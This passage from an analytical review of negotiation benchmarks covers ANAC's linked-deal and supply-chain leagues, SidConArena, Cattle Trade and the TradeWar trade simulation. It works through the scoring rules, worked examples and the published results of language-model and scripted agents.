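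In scenarios where the buyer cares only about the total quantity, its 1,296 combinations reduce to 21 totals, from 0 to 20 units, and a program can store one value for each total after each seller. This is dynamic programming, which the entrant Astrat3m used. It reduces the work less if the buyer also cares which seller supplied the goods. Other teams examined only a sample of the combinations or worked towards a target that they adjusted along the way.

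### How the joint winners work

RUFL, built by Garrett Seo and colleagues at Rutgers University, searches a tree of possible deals, with one level for each negotiation and one branch for each possible result. It calculates a value for the end of each branch, then works backwards, averaging the branches at every point. To keep the search manageable, it stops at a certain depth and uses the pessimistic assumption that no further deals will follow.

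RUFL gets the probabilities for these averages by applying a softmax, a formula that turns a list of values into weights, to its own expected utilities. The fourth seller could supply from 0 to 5 units, which would give the buyer utilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. If each additional 0.1 of utility makes a result 2.7 times as likely, the average is 0.93 and the buyer refuses the third seller's 5 units. If each additional 0.1 instead makes a result 2.7 times less likely, as it might with a hostile seller, the average is 0.77 and the buyer accepts. RUFL's probabilities come from the buyer's preferences and contain no evidence about what the seller wants.

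RUFL learns about its opponent during each negotiation. It rejects every offer until the last step and makes demands that favor itself. As offers arrive, it calculates what they would be worth to it and fits a curve to estimate how far the opponent will eventually concede. In its final proposal, it asks for about that much. Waiting does not reduce a deal's utility in this league, but the plan relies on the opponent conceding as the deadline approaches.

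The other joint winner, SAC Agent from the University of Tehran, is named after soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. The trained policy controls how quickly the agent lowers its demands. Aydoğan and colleagues classify SAC Agent as pessimistic.

### Results that do not clearly reward planning

Seventeen teams entered the league and 12 reached the final. An agent's score is the average of its mean utilities as centre agent and as edge agent. The table covers the five finalists whose assumptions Aydoğan and colleagues identify.

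| Place | Agent | Assumption about later deals | As centre | As edge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RUFL | Contingent | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| 1 | SAC Agent | Pessimistic | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| 3 | UfunATAgent | Pessimistic | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |
| 5 | Wagent | Contingent or optimistic | 0.610 | 0.090 | 0.350 |
| 8 | ProbaBot | Contingent | 0.496 | 0.087 | 0.292 |

Centre scores largely decided the ranking. They ranged from 0.363 to 0.733 across the 12 finalists, while edge scores ranged only from 0.064 to 0.094. CARC2025 had the best edge score but finished last.

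Aydoğan and colleagues argue that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance. Yet two of the top three agents ignored future deals, and SAC Agent had the highest centre score. The agents also differed in how they made and accepted offers, so good bargaining within each negotiation may have made up for poor planning across them. A fairer test would give all agents the same bargaining tactics and vary only how they value later deals.

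The scenarios may also favour pessimistic agents. A buyer that ignores later negotiations will try to get 5 units from the first seller and 5 from the second, which is a perfect result if both agree. The organisers' smallest example is harder for such agents. Claire phones two friends, one after the other, to arrange dinners. Tuesday alone is worth 0.7 to her, Monday alone 0.5, and Monday and Wednesday together 0.9. If she considers only the first call, she chooses Tuesday, and any second dinner would then reduce her utility to 0.3. If she starts with Monday, she does better on average as long as her second friend is more than 50% likely to agree to Wednesday.

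The rankings also changed between qualifying and the final. In the qualifying scores reported in ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), ProbaBot ranked second among the eventual finalists and UfunATAgent eleventh. ProbaBot then finished eighth in the final, and UfunATAgent finished third. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such large changes, because each finalist played more than 21,000 negotiations as centre agent in each of the final's two runs. Some agents probably did better against weaker opponents than against the other finalists.

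The league isolates planning across deals, because one agent has to make its separate agreements fit together and cannot revise them. It does not cover several parties bound by a single agreement that changes over time. The sellers never deal with one another, and nothing the buyer does later can change what an earlier seller receives. In the flood barrier case, by contrast, A's payoff depends on whether B and C reach a deal.

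### Factories that sell goods they have not made

In ANAC's Supply Chain Management League, any agent's own commitments can put it at risk. Each agent runs a factory that buys a product from factories one level up the supply chain, processes it and sells the result to factories one level down. In the Standard track, it negotiates with its suppliers and customers at the same time. According to *Supply Chain Management League (Standard)* by Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), each contract sets a price, a quantity and a delivery day, and is binding once both sides agree. Agents are scored on their profit over many simulated days.

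If a factory buys too few inputs or lacks the capacity to process them, it can deliver less than it promised. It then earns nothing on the missing units and pays a penalty equal to their number, times the product's recent trading price, times the factory's penalty rate for that day.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer offers to buy 3 more units at 20 each from a factory that has already sold everything it can make from its current stock. Inputs cost 10 per unit and processing costs 2, so the order would earn a profit of 3 × (20 − 10 − 2) = 24. If the factory signs and then cannot buy any inputs, it pays a penalty, which is 3 × 20 × 0.6 = 36 at a trading price of 20 and a penalty rate of 0.6. Signing is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the inputs is above 36/(24 + 36), or 60 per cent. The factory could buy the inputs first, but it would have to pay for them and store them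 even if the customer went elsewhere.

Penalties are weaker than RICE-N's action masks, which make a forbidden choice impossible, but they still leave little reason to break a contract on purpose. Under the settings in the rules, agreed prices can differ from the trading price by about 10 per cent in either direction. A factory short of capacity could therefore gain at most about 20 per cent of the trading price per unit by dropping its lowest-priced order to fill its highest-priced one. Average penalty rates range from 20 to 100 per cent, so deliberate breaches rarely pay while prices are steady. The simulator also publishes a daily list of breaches, which other agents can use when choosing partners.

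A breach does not harm the customer, because Mohammed and colleagues treat all contracts as honoured, as if the seller had hurriedly found the goods elsewhere, and calculate each factory's profit independently of the others'. A factory therefore has to judge whether it can keep its own promises but need not worry that a supplier will fail to deliver.

Negotiating with everyone at once also risks overcommitting. If a buyer that needs 10 units asks four sellers for 4 each and all accept, it must pay for 16. This is the main difficulty in the league's simpler OneShot track, where goods perish at the end of the day and each agent only buys or only sells. Price hardly matters there because the rules in Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)*, allow only two prices, which are neighbouring whole numbers.

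### Cautious rules and complex models

Aydoğan and colleagues report that, for the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied on rules designed for this market rather than on complex models of their opponents. AS0, which won the Standard track with a score of 1.009, works out what a unit will cost to make and store and refuses to sell for less. CostAverseAgent, one of three joint winners of the OneShot track, also prioritizes avoiding losses over seeking large profits.

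This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the winning programs differed from the others in many ways. The OneShot results were also close. The three winners scored between 1.0892 and 1.0896, while the previous year's winner, which the organisers ran again for comparison, scored 1.0915 (ANAC, 2025). In earlier years since 2020, every finalist had beaten the previous winner. Entrants may be approaching the best score this market allows, in which case better models of opponents would add little.

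Simple strategies have done well in other ANAC tests too. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite MiCRO, which neither learns nor models its opponent, yet outperformed the strongest entrants from four years of the competition by exploiting regularities in the standard scenarios. Its success may therefore reflect how simple those scenarios were, and may not carry over to negotiation in general.

### Language models in the 2026 competition

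In 2026 the Automated Negotiation League dropped linked deals. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) describes a contest in which two agents negotiate a single deal and are rewarded for misleading the opponent as well as for the agreement. The Supply Chain Management League ran both its tracks again.

The new Human-Agent Negotiation League officially used language models. In this league, programs exchange offers and free text with one person at a time. Entrants could build an agent just by writing prompts for a language model, according to ANAC's *Call for Submissions*. The agents first negotiated with language models that imitated people of different personalities, and the organisers then selected some agents to face human negotiators recruited online. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) lists 19 entrants in the official competition, which ended in August with awards for the agents'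 own gains and for their human partners' ratings.

ANAC's *HAN 2026 Template Documentation* required every entrant that used a language model to use the same one, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Entrants could also limit the model to adding messages to a conventional strategy, or fill in prepared sentences without it. The league therefore compares prompts and strategies built around one small model, and its rankings don't measure how well the strongest language models negotiate.

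## SidConArena: binding trades in a multiplayer economy

SidConArena, a benchmark from June 2026, places language models in a multiplayer trading economy. The models are more capable than the one in ANAC's human-agent league. Players talk in free text, but only formal proposals can transfer goods, and nobody can undo a trade once both sides have confirmed it. After a trade, players can make and bid for only what their remaining goods allow.

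The rules come from a board game by TauCeti Deichmann in which four to nine players run alien civilisations. Tabletop Gaming's *Sidereal Confluence* (2022) describes six rounds of trading, production and bidding, in which all players want to run all their machines but none has enough resources to do so alone. A trade can therefore benefit both sides, even though they are competing for the highest final score.

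### One round of the game

Each player has a stock of resources, such as Energy, Food, Culture and Industry, and a set of converters, which turn some resources into others. One converter turns three Energy into one Hypertech. At the start of the round, the language model writes a plan based on its stock, its converters and what it can see of the other players' goods.

In the trading phase, players can post on a public bulletin board, either in free text or as a list of goods they want and can offer. Posts don't transfer goods, and a player that posts "I'll keep my Energy for you" can still sell it to someone else. To trade, a player sends another player a proposal with exact quantities on each side, plus a message. If the other player accepts, the program checks that both own the goods and swaps them immediately, so researchers don't have to work out from the conversation what the players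 agreed. After the swap, a player can get its goods back only by buying them.

In the production phase, each player chooses which converters to run, and the program checks that the player has the inputs. In the board game, all converters run at the same time, so the output of one cannot feed another in the same round. Players therefore have to collect every input while trading is open.

The round ends with an auction for colonies and technologies, which their owners keep in later rounds. Players pay in Ships, another resource. They submit sealed bids simultaneously, one for each type of asset, and choose from what is on offer in order of their bids.

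An invented example shows how the phases depend on each other. A player has two Energy and two Ships, the cheapest colony costs two Ships, and a neighbour offers to sell the player one Energy for one Ship. If the player accepts, it can run the converter to make a Hypertech, but it will have too few Ships to bid in the auction. If it refuses, it can bid for the colony, but its two Energy go unused this round. The right choice depends on what the colony will produce over the rest of the game, which the player has to estimate before it trades.

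The stock of goods takes the place of a commitment state here. It reflects every past trade, but neither side owes anything once a trade is made. A converter that needs three Energy produces nothing from two, so it resembles an all-or-nothing goal. A player that has bought two and needs a third is a little like B at the flood barrier, because the last seller can ask for a higher price. But the player is less exposed than B, because it can keep the two Energy for the next round or resell them.

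### Self-play and a mixed tournament

SidConArena tested models including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen-Plus and several DeepSeek models. It gave every model the same prompts and rules, without training any for the game. A player's score is the value of its holdings after the last round.

The developers ran self-play games and a separate 20-game tournament between different models, and calculated Elo ratings from the tournament. In chess, a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent against them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the strongest performers. Twenty games are few for ranking this many models, especially as starting positions differ and a single auction can change a game, so small differences in rating mean little.

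The two tests detect different weaknesses. If one copy of a model overpays another by two points, the average score in self-play stays the same, because the seller gains what the buyer loses. Self-play scores do fall when players miss useful trades, leave converters idle or invest badly. Soft bargaining should lower a model's results much more in the mixed tournament, where the gain goes to a rival model. But the Elo rating also depends on production and bidding, so it does not isolate negotiating skill any more than a final score in Diplomacy does.

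The developers also recorded whether the models' actions were valid and how fully the players used their converters. The models often submitted valid actions that made poor economic sense. To explain weak play, the developers read game logs and picked out examples. Their findings about Ship prices, passive bargaining and late investment come from these examples, so they show that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

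### Three Industry for one Ship

In one recorded trade, GPT-4o mini gave DeepSeek-V3.2 three Industry for one Ship. The game values an Industry at 1 and a Ship at about 1, so GPT-4o mini lost about 2. It judged the deal highly favourable because it had obtained a Ship. The developers suggest that models rely on an idea from their training that ships are rare and important, rather than on the values the game gives them.

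They give three more examples.

| Model | Gives | Gets or asks for | Listed value given | Listed value received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (trade) | 3 Industry | 1 Ship | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (offer) | 2 Food | 1 Ship | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (trade) | 1 Ship | 2 Culture | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen-Plus (offer) | 1 Ship | 4 Culture and 1 Biotech | 1 | 5.5 |

Paying more than 1 for a Ship can be reasonable, because players also use Ships to bid in auctions. The printed values in the original board game are only approximate, and Meeple Mountain's *Sidereal Confluence Game Review* notes that players may value their goods differently as the situation changes.

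Suppose a player has three Ships and three Industry, with a total listed value of 6. The player needs four Ships to win a colony that will produce goods worth 2 in every remaining round. Another player offers one Ship for all three Industry. If a losing bidder keeps its Ships, the possible results are as follows.

| What happens | Value at the end |
|---|---|
| No trade, no colony | 6 |
| Buys the Ship and wins the colony with four rounds left | 8 |
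| Buys the Ship and wins the colony with two rounds left | 4 |
| Buys the Ship but loses the auction anyway | 4 |

With four rounds left, the purchase is worthwhile if the player has a better than even chance of winning the colony. With two rounds left, the purchase loses value even if the bid succeeds. After the last auction, a Ship can no longer be used to bid, so any premium is wasted.

The DeepSeek-V3.2 trade shows a problem with using the listed values as the standard. By those values, DeepSeek made a profit of 1, but the developers count the sale as a misjudgement because it gave up a bidding resource for too little. That can be true only if the Ship was worth more than 2 to DeepSeek at that moment. If a Ship can be worth more than 2 to a player, Claude Opus 4's offer of two Food for one Ship may also have been sensible.

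Qwen-Plus's price is also hard to call an error, since sellers often open high and negotiate down. Its claim that the price had passed its own fairness check is stranger. Claude Opus 4 also called its offer a fair-value trade while offering twice the listed value, but it wanted the Ships for bidding, which could justify the premium. A stronger test would check, for every Ship purchase in the logs, whether the buyer later won an asset worth the premium.

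### Accepting the first reasonable offer

In another transcript, a player had a scarce Hypertech token that several others wanted. The player received one offer, called it reasonable and accepted immediately, without making a counter-offer or asking the other buyers what they would offer. According to the developers, the models tend to be polite and acknowledge what others need, but rarely use competition between buyers to get a better deal.

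Accepting quickly can be sensible if the buyer may go elsewhere. Suppose the token is worth 3 to its owner, the first buyer offers 4, and a second buyer might pay 6. If asking the second buyer means losing the first offer, the owner should ask only if the chance of getting 6 is above one in three. If the first offer stays open, the owner loses nothing by asking. The player in the transcript apparently did not consider either possibility.

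The set-up may encourage this behaviour. SidConArena divides each model's work among several modules, and the trading module is partly meant to check that incoming proposals leave both sides better off. A model that accepts any such proposal passes this check, even if it could have got much more. The developers did not test the models without this module, so we can't tell from the transcripts how much of the behaviour comes from the models' own habits and how much from their instructions.

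Other work suggests that the habit is more general. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models correctly inferred what the other side wanted and moved their offers in that direction, but on those turns their own gain on the issues they valued most was typically near zero or negative. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which trains a seller to deal with several buyers, starts from the premise that standard language models are too agreeable and close many deals at the expense of profit. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's results in TERMS-Bench fit this description.

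### Investing too late

The developers' example of poor planning is a player that seemed careful in every round. It saved resources, kept its stock balanced and avoided actions that required more than it had. But it bought few productive assets early on, so it later had few resources to turn into points.

Early purchases matter because they produce for longer. In a six-round game, a colony won at the end of the first round can produce in five more rounds, while one won at the end of the fourth can produce in only two. If each produces 2 points' worth of goods per round, the first yields 10 points' worth and the second yields 4, not counting anything the player could build with the early goods. Immediate payoff, the simplest rule that Benac and colleagues tested, would also undervalue such a purchase, because the player gives up the Ships at once but receives the colony's output later.

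The harness prompted each model to write a long-term plan at the start of every round. Writing a new plan each round may still make it easy to keep postponing investment. The transcript shows this pattern in one player's game, but the developers do not report how much higher the player's score would have been with an earlier purchase.

### Deals that SidConArena leaves out

The board game allows a wider range of agreements. Players can trade future production, and deals are binding "even across turns", according to the publisher's page (WizKids, *Sidereal Confluence*). A player who can't deliver loses victory points (Nerdist, *Sidereal Confluence is the Sci-Fi Negotiation Game Full of Weird*).

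SidConArena has no deferred payment. If a player needs one more Energy to make a Hypertech but has nothing to offer in return, it can't buy the Energy now and pay from next round's production, so both sides may lose a profitable trade. A player can write that it will return a favour, but the program does not record or enforce the promise.

SidConArena also lacks conditional deals. A player that needs Energy from two neighbours can't make its purchase from one depend on the other selling too. It has to buy from one first and risk the other refusing or raising its price. A conditional contract would remove that risk, as it did at the flood barrier.

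Because trades swap goods immediately, players also don't have to judge whether a partner will deliver. SidConArena therefore tests how models value goods and choose trades. It doesn't test how they handle the gap between agreement and delivery, which TradeWar covers, or enforceable promises about future actions, which CT-Bench covers.

### Cattle Trade

Cattle Trade, a benchmark from May 2026, makes it easier to judge whether a player overpaid, because a simple formula determines the value of each asset. It uses the card game Kuhhandel, in which players collect sets of four matching animals over 50 to 60 turns. The final score is the total value of a player's complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. A set of horses alone scores 1,000. Adding a set of donkeys, which has a face value of 500, raises the score by 2,000, to (1,000 + 500) × 2 = 3,000. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash paid well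 above face value to complete its fourth set and still made a net gain of about 1,800 points.

On its turn, a player either auctions a new card or challenges an opponent who owns the same kind of animal. In an auction, the others bid, and the auctioneer either sells to the highest bidder or pays that bidder the same amount and keeps the card. In a challenge, the player offers a hidden pile of money. The opponent can take the pile unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. If the opponent counters, the two swap piles, and whoever offered more gets the animal. If the challenger offers 60 and the opponent 50, the challenger wins the animal at a net cost of 10.

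Players cannot take back money or animals after an exchange. A winning bid is also final unless the bidder can't pay, in which case it must reveal its money and the auction restarts. The players cannot talk to each other, so the game tests bidding and bluffing more than verbal negotiation.

The developers ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three simple scripts. Gemini 3 Flash came first. A script called TrackerAgent, which keeps count of the cards, came second, ahead of the other six models. The table gives figures for some of the players from 98 of the games.

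| Player | Points per coin spent (median) | Auctions with a bid it couldn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.77 | 0.00% |
| TrackerAgent (script) | 1.55 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.46 | 0.35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.70 | 0.49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69 | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.23 | 1.20% |

The developers conclude that spending well matters more than spending a lot. However, points per coin is partly bound to track the ranking, because it is the final score divided by spending and the ranking also comes from the final score. The timing of bids is more informative. Relative to the value of the set, Gemini 3 Flash bid almost ten times as much late in the game as early on, when completing a set was still far off. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid heavily throughout and came last. In one game it ran out of money, then challenged an opponent with an offer of zero coins and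 lost to a counter-offer of 10.

Some other apparent mistakes are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. It may not have noticed that it was already winning, but the developers could not rule out that it was deliberately trying to secure the card. The evidence on bluffing is mixed. An earlier workshop paper, *CATTLE TRADE*, reported that pure bluffing did badly in 33 games with six models. In the later games, TrackerAgent offered nothing in 27 per cent of its challenges and still finished second.

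The scripts had some advantages. They worked with exact data, while the language models had to read the game state from text, and the developers ran the models at low reasoning effort. The results therefore show that cheap models can lose to a short set of rules when they do little reasoning. Neither Cattle Trade nor SidConArena appears to have any published results for the stronger models released since.

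## TradeWar: from an accepted proposal to delivered trade

In SidConArena, goods change hands as soon as both players confirm a trade. In TradeWar, an October 2026 simulation of international trade, countries agree on terms first and find out later how much trade those terms produce. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) argue that most benchmarks stop at the agreement and so don't measure whether carrying it out creates any value. They also built an agent for the simulation, TACTIC, and compared it with four simpler agents.

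In TradeWar, six fictional countries trade for 20 quarters, or five years. Each has import and export targets for certain products. A country sees its own economy and a public board of tariffs and economic indicators, but not the other countries' targets or limits. Talks open only in the first quarter of each year. In the other three quarters, the program carries out trade under the existing terms. Countries can also act alone, for example by changing their import barriers or subsidising an industry.

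### One agreement, step by step

Kong and colleagues describe two games in which TACTIC runs Country C, a manufacturing exporter. In the earlier game, C asked Country B to buy a larger share of its vehicles from C. B refused, and C's shortfall against its vehicle export target fell only from 18 to 17 per cent. In the later game, C asked about machinery instead.

The two countries, B and C, first settle an agenda and then take turns sending messages for up to 50 rounds. C asks for its share of B's machinery imports to rise by about 6.5 percentage points and for a small cut in B's tariff, and B accepts. The deal now counts towards the agreement rate, but nothing in either economy has changed.

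The program converts the proposal into a fixed form that records the two countries, the product, which country exports it, whether the term concerns a tariff or a share, the size of the change and how long it lasts. The form can't record a general promise of better market access.

The program then checks that each term is valid. The term must involve only the two countries in the talks, a trade route for the product must exist, and an importer's shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent. The program may correct an obvious mix-up between exporter and importer, but it discards any other term that fails.

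Each country then decides whether to sign, and it can refuse even if it accepted the proposal in the talks. Kong and colleagues' descriptions differ on whether the term is checked for validity before or after the countries sign, but in both versions an invalid term has no effect. If the term is valid and both countries sign, the program changes B's tariff and C's share.

At the end of each quarter, the program settles trade. It multiplies each supplier's share by the importer's total demand to get the quantity requested, then calculates how much each exporter can deliver. Over the year, C's shortfall in machinery exports fell from 22 to 9 per cent, and its score on the Economic Health Index rose from 58 to 62.

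The index combines six scores, each between 0 and 1, with fixed weights. The last two columns show an invented country.

| Component | Weight | Full score | Zero score | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 20 | 10% or more | −5% or less | 4% | 12.0 |
| Unemployment | 15 | 0% | 25% or more | 5% | 12.0 |
| Inflation | 15 | 2% | 8% or more, or −4% or less | 3% | 12.5 |
| Trade balance | 20 | Imports equal exports | Gap of 10% of GDP or more | Deficit of 3% | 14.0 |
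| Export targets | 15 | Met exactly | Missed completely | Missed by 20% | 12.0 |
| Import targets | 15 | Met exactly | Missed completely | Missed by 30% | 10.5 |
| Total | 100 | | | | 73.0 |

A trade surplus lowers the index as much as a deficit of the same size, and exporting more than the target lowers it as much as exporting too little. A deal can therefore close one gap and still lower the index, for instance by unbalancing trade.

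The weights also allow a rough check on C's machinery deal. Cutting the shortfall by 13 percentage points adds at most 0.13 × 15, or about 2 points, through the export score. The rest of C's gain, at least 2 points, must have come through other parts of the index, where other deals may have contributed.

### What a deal does to everyone else

When an importer raises one supplier's share, the other suppliers' shares shrink in proportion. Suppose an importer buys 10 per cent of its steel from P, 60 per cent from Q and 30 per cent from R, and signs a deal that raises P's share to 30 per cent. The combined share of Q and R falls from 90 per cent to 70 per cent, so the program multiplies each of their shares by 70/90. Q falls to 46.7 per cent and R to 23.3 per cent, although neither took part in the talks.

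P's new share can also be cut. If the importer later signs a deal that puts Q back at 60 per cent, only 40 per cent is left for P and R. P drops to 22.5 per cent and R to 17.5. The formula doesn't protect shares that a supplier secured in an earlier agreement, so a signed share in TradeWar is less secure than a commitment in Benac and colleagues' games.

Exporters can also produce only a limited amount. Suppose an exporter can produce 60 units and two importers, S and T, request 50 and 40. The requests total 90, so at equal priority each importer gets two-thirds of its request, or 33.3 units for S and 26.7 for T. If S had twice T's priority weight, the split would be 42.9 and 17.1.

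Suppose T needs 100 units in total and requests 40 from this exporter because it has just raised the exporter's share from 10 to 40 per cent.

| | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| S receives from the exporter | 50 | 33.3 |
| T receives from the exporter | 10 | 26.7 |
| T receives from its other suppliers | 90 | 60 |
| Exporter's total sales | 60 | 60 |
| T's total supply | 100 | 86.7 |

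The exporter's share is four times as large after the deal, but it sells no more than before. T had everything it needed before the deal and is now 13.3 units short, because it cut its other suppliers' shares to make room for goods that never arrived. S loses a third of its supply. The deal is still valid and signed by both sides, and it would raise the agreement rate.

### Two ways for an agreement to fail

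Kong and colleagues call the first kind of failure a superficial agreement trap. The two sides reach a consensus in conversation, but it never becomes a valid term, perhaps because the wording is too vague or the trade route doesn't exist. In the second kind, an execution-binding failure, the terms are valid but deliver little, as with T's deal. Real trade deals can also deliver less than promised. Andrew Mullen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that, according to the Peterson Institute for International Economics, China bought none of the additional $200 billion of US exports it had promised under the deal signed in January 2020.

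One of the paper's cases compares two versions of a negotiation between Country C and Country F. In the first, they agree on broad access for C's machinery. C's export shortfall falls only from 24 to 21 per cent, and its index stays around 55 to 57. In the second, F insists on specific limits, and they sign a narrower package of one share and one tariff. C's shortfall falls to 10 per cent, and its index rises to the mid-60s.

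The case shows that specific terms can be more effective than friendly general ones. It is less clear which of the two failures occurred, since Kong and colleagues write that the broad deal was either discarded at the validity check or too weak to affect exports.

### Five agents and 100 games

Two of the five agents are conventional programs. The Random agent picks among the permitted actions, and the RuleBased agent proposes small packages aimed at its largest shortfalls. The other three run on the language model GPT-4o mini and are all told to reason step by step. PromptLLM has only the current situation, while MemoryLLM can also look up earlier events in the same game.

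TACTIC adds four modules. The first stores past deals with a score for how they turned out, the second profiles each opponent's reliability and willingness to concede, and the third plans a main demand with a fallback. After settlement, the fourth assesses whether a deal failed and writes a short lesson for TACTIC. A conventional program also checks TACTIC's proposals against the rules before TACTIC signs.

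In each game, one type of agent ran three countries and another type ran the other three. Each of the five types played every other type, with five games for each ordered pairing, for 100 games in total. The agents swapped countries between games so that none benefited from a stronger starting position.

| Agent | Final index | Agreement rate | Targets completed | Cumulative GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
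| TACTIC | 68.8 | 85% | 71.3% | 4.0% |
| MemoryLLM | 60.2 | 80% | 54.8% | 2.1% |
| PromptLLM | 57.1 | 75% | 43.6% | 1.3% |
| RuleBased | 46.9 | 35% | 28.4% | 0.5% |
| Random | 38.4 | 15% | 9.2% | −0.6% |

TACTIC had the best average, but MemoryLLM scored higher against RuleBased, 65.4 to 63.1. Each figure comes from only five games, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Is the agreement rate a poor proxy?

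Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor proxy for the value of a deal once it is carried out. Their main example is PromptLLM, which reached agreement 75 per cent of the time but scored only 57.1 on the index. These figures are on different scales, though, so the gap between them means little. Random's index, for example, is more than twice its agreement rate, but that does not mean its deals were good.

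The five agents rank in the same order on all four measures, so the table doesn't show a reversal either. Agreement rate alone would have identified the winner, and its correlation with the index is about 0.96.

The agreement rate is a misleading measure of how far apart the agents are. PromptLLM's agreement rate is 40 points higher than RuleBased's, and its index is 10.2 points higher. TACTIC's index is a further 11.7 points above PromptLLM's, although its agreement rate is only 10 points higher. Among the three language-model agents, small differences in agreement rate accompany large differences in value, so a benchmark that measured only agreement would make these agents look much more similar than they are.

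Even this doesn't show where value was lost, because Kong and colleagues don't report how many accepted proposals went unsigned, how many failed the validity check, or how much of the requested trade exporters delivered. PromptLLM may have lost deals at one of these stages, or it may have signed valid deals for the wrong products. It may also have chosen worse policies when acting alone, which also affect the index. Counts for each stage would help distinguish between these explanations.

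In other benchmarks, but not in TradeWar, some models that reach agreement more often gain less. In TERMS-Bench, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate but a low share of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 had the second-lowest agreement rate of the 13 models but captured the second-largest surplus. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), every model settled at least 96 per cent of its negotiations with honest suppliers, and the models that gained most per deal were the ones that occasionally held out until the talks collapsed.

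These results support Kong and colleagues' general claim, but for a different reason. Doubao's deals were carried out as agreed, but at prices that gave it too little. In TradeWar, a country can also negotiate good terms and then not receive the goods.

### Learning from delivered trade

A second experiment tested whether agents improve when they can carry the results of past deals into new games. Each agent played 20 games in a row against PromptLLM, always with the same countries, and Kong and colleagues repeated the series three times. They compared the full TACTIC with a version that had the same modules but kept no information between games. MemoryLLM also started each game afresh.

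| Agent | Average index, games 1–3 | Average index, games 18–20 |
|---|---|---|
| TACTIC | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| TACTIC without carried-over updates | 58.4 | 65.2 |
| MemoryLLM | Not given | 62.5 |

The version without carried-over updates gained 6.8 points, although it could not learn from one game to the next and its opponent didn't learn either. The later games may have been easier, since all the agents faced the same sequence of starting conditions, or chance may have played a part. TACTIC's full gain of 15 points therefore overstates what it learned. The 8-point difference between the two versions at the end is a better estimate, though each late average covers only nine games.

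This is still the paper's clearest evidence that information about delivery is useful to a negotiator, because both versions use the same language model and modules and started level. The carried-over lessons can change what a negotiator asks for. For example, after B refused, C switched its request from vehicles to machinery rather than finding better arguments for vehicles.

### Two shocks

Kong and colleagues also ran games with two kinds of shock. In the technology-controls scenario, one country can no longer export a high-technology product to a particular partner. In the energy crisis, the main energy exporter's capacity and export target are both halved. The table shows how far each agent's index fell from its score in matching games without a shock. Each condition had 12 games.

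| Agent | Technology controls | Energy crisis |
|---|---|---|
| TACTIC | −16.7% | −25.3% |
| MemoryLLM | −29.6% | −38.1% |
| PromptLLM | −32.2% | −42.3% |

TACTIC lost least under both shocks, which fits its design, because its plans include a fallback product or partner. But both shocks begin in the first quarter and last the whole game, so no country is held to an agreement it signed before conditions changed. The games therefore test how well agents negotiate under harder conditions. A shock in the third year would test whether they had left themselves room to adapt, which is one of the main difficulties with binding commitments.

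### How much depends on the set-up

Kong and colleagues chose the weights of the index themselves and acknowledge that other weights might change the rankings. The size of TACTIC's lead depends heavily on the weight given to import and export targets, which make up 30 of the 100 points. If the share of targets completed is the average of the two target scores, removing the targets and rescaling the rest gives rough scores of 68 for TACTIC and 63 for both PromptLLM and MemoryLLM. TACTIC would still win, but its lead over PromptLLM would shrink from 11.7 points to about 5, and MemoryLLM's lead over PromptLLM would disappear. Rewarding targets is still reasonable, since they are what the countries negotiate about.

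TACTIC also benefited from being designed together with its test. Its memory scores deals by how they were carried out, and its reflection step looks for the same two failures that the benchmark is meant to expose. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) warns that papers introducing a new method often overstate its superiority, and suggests that their comparisons between older methods are less biased. In TradeWar, the comparison between older methods shows MemoryLLM leading PromptLLM by 3.1 points, which is much less impressive. Kong and colleagues mention the risk, describing TACTIC as a strong baseline for this kind of feedback and noting that its advantage may not carry over to simpler bargaining.

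The modules do seem to matter within the simulation. Without them, TACTIC's framework scored 51.6, 5.5 points below PromptLLM. Successively adding memory, opponent profiles, planning and reflection raised the score to 55.3, 59.0, 63.9 and 68.8. The framework alone therefore doesn't explain TACTIC's lead, although the gain from each module might have been different if Kong and colleagues had added them in another order.

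TradeWar's largest limitation is that all three of its language-model agents use GPT-4o mini. OpenAI released this model in July 2024 (*GPT‑4o mini*, 2024), more than two years before the benchmark appeared, and it came last in TERMS-Bench by a wide margin. OpenAI plans to shut it down in its standard API on 14 January 2027, after which few researchers will be able to repeat the experiments exactly.

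A stronger model might avoid many of these bad deals without any of TACTIC's modules. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment between a buyer and a seller, both language models. The nine models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. The strongest models also took slightly longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds instead of 2.75, so faster agreement did not indicate better contracts.

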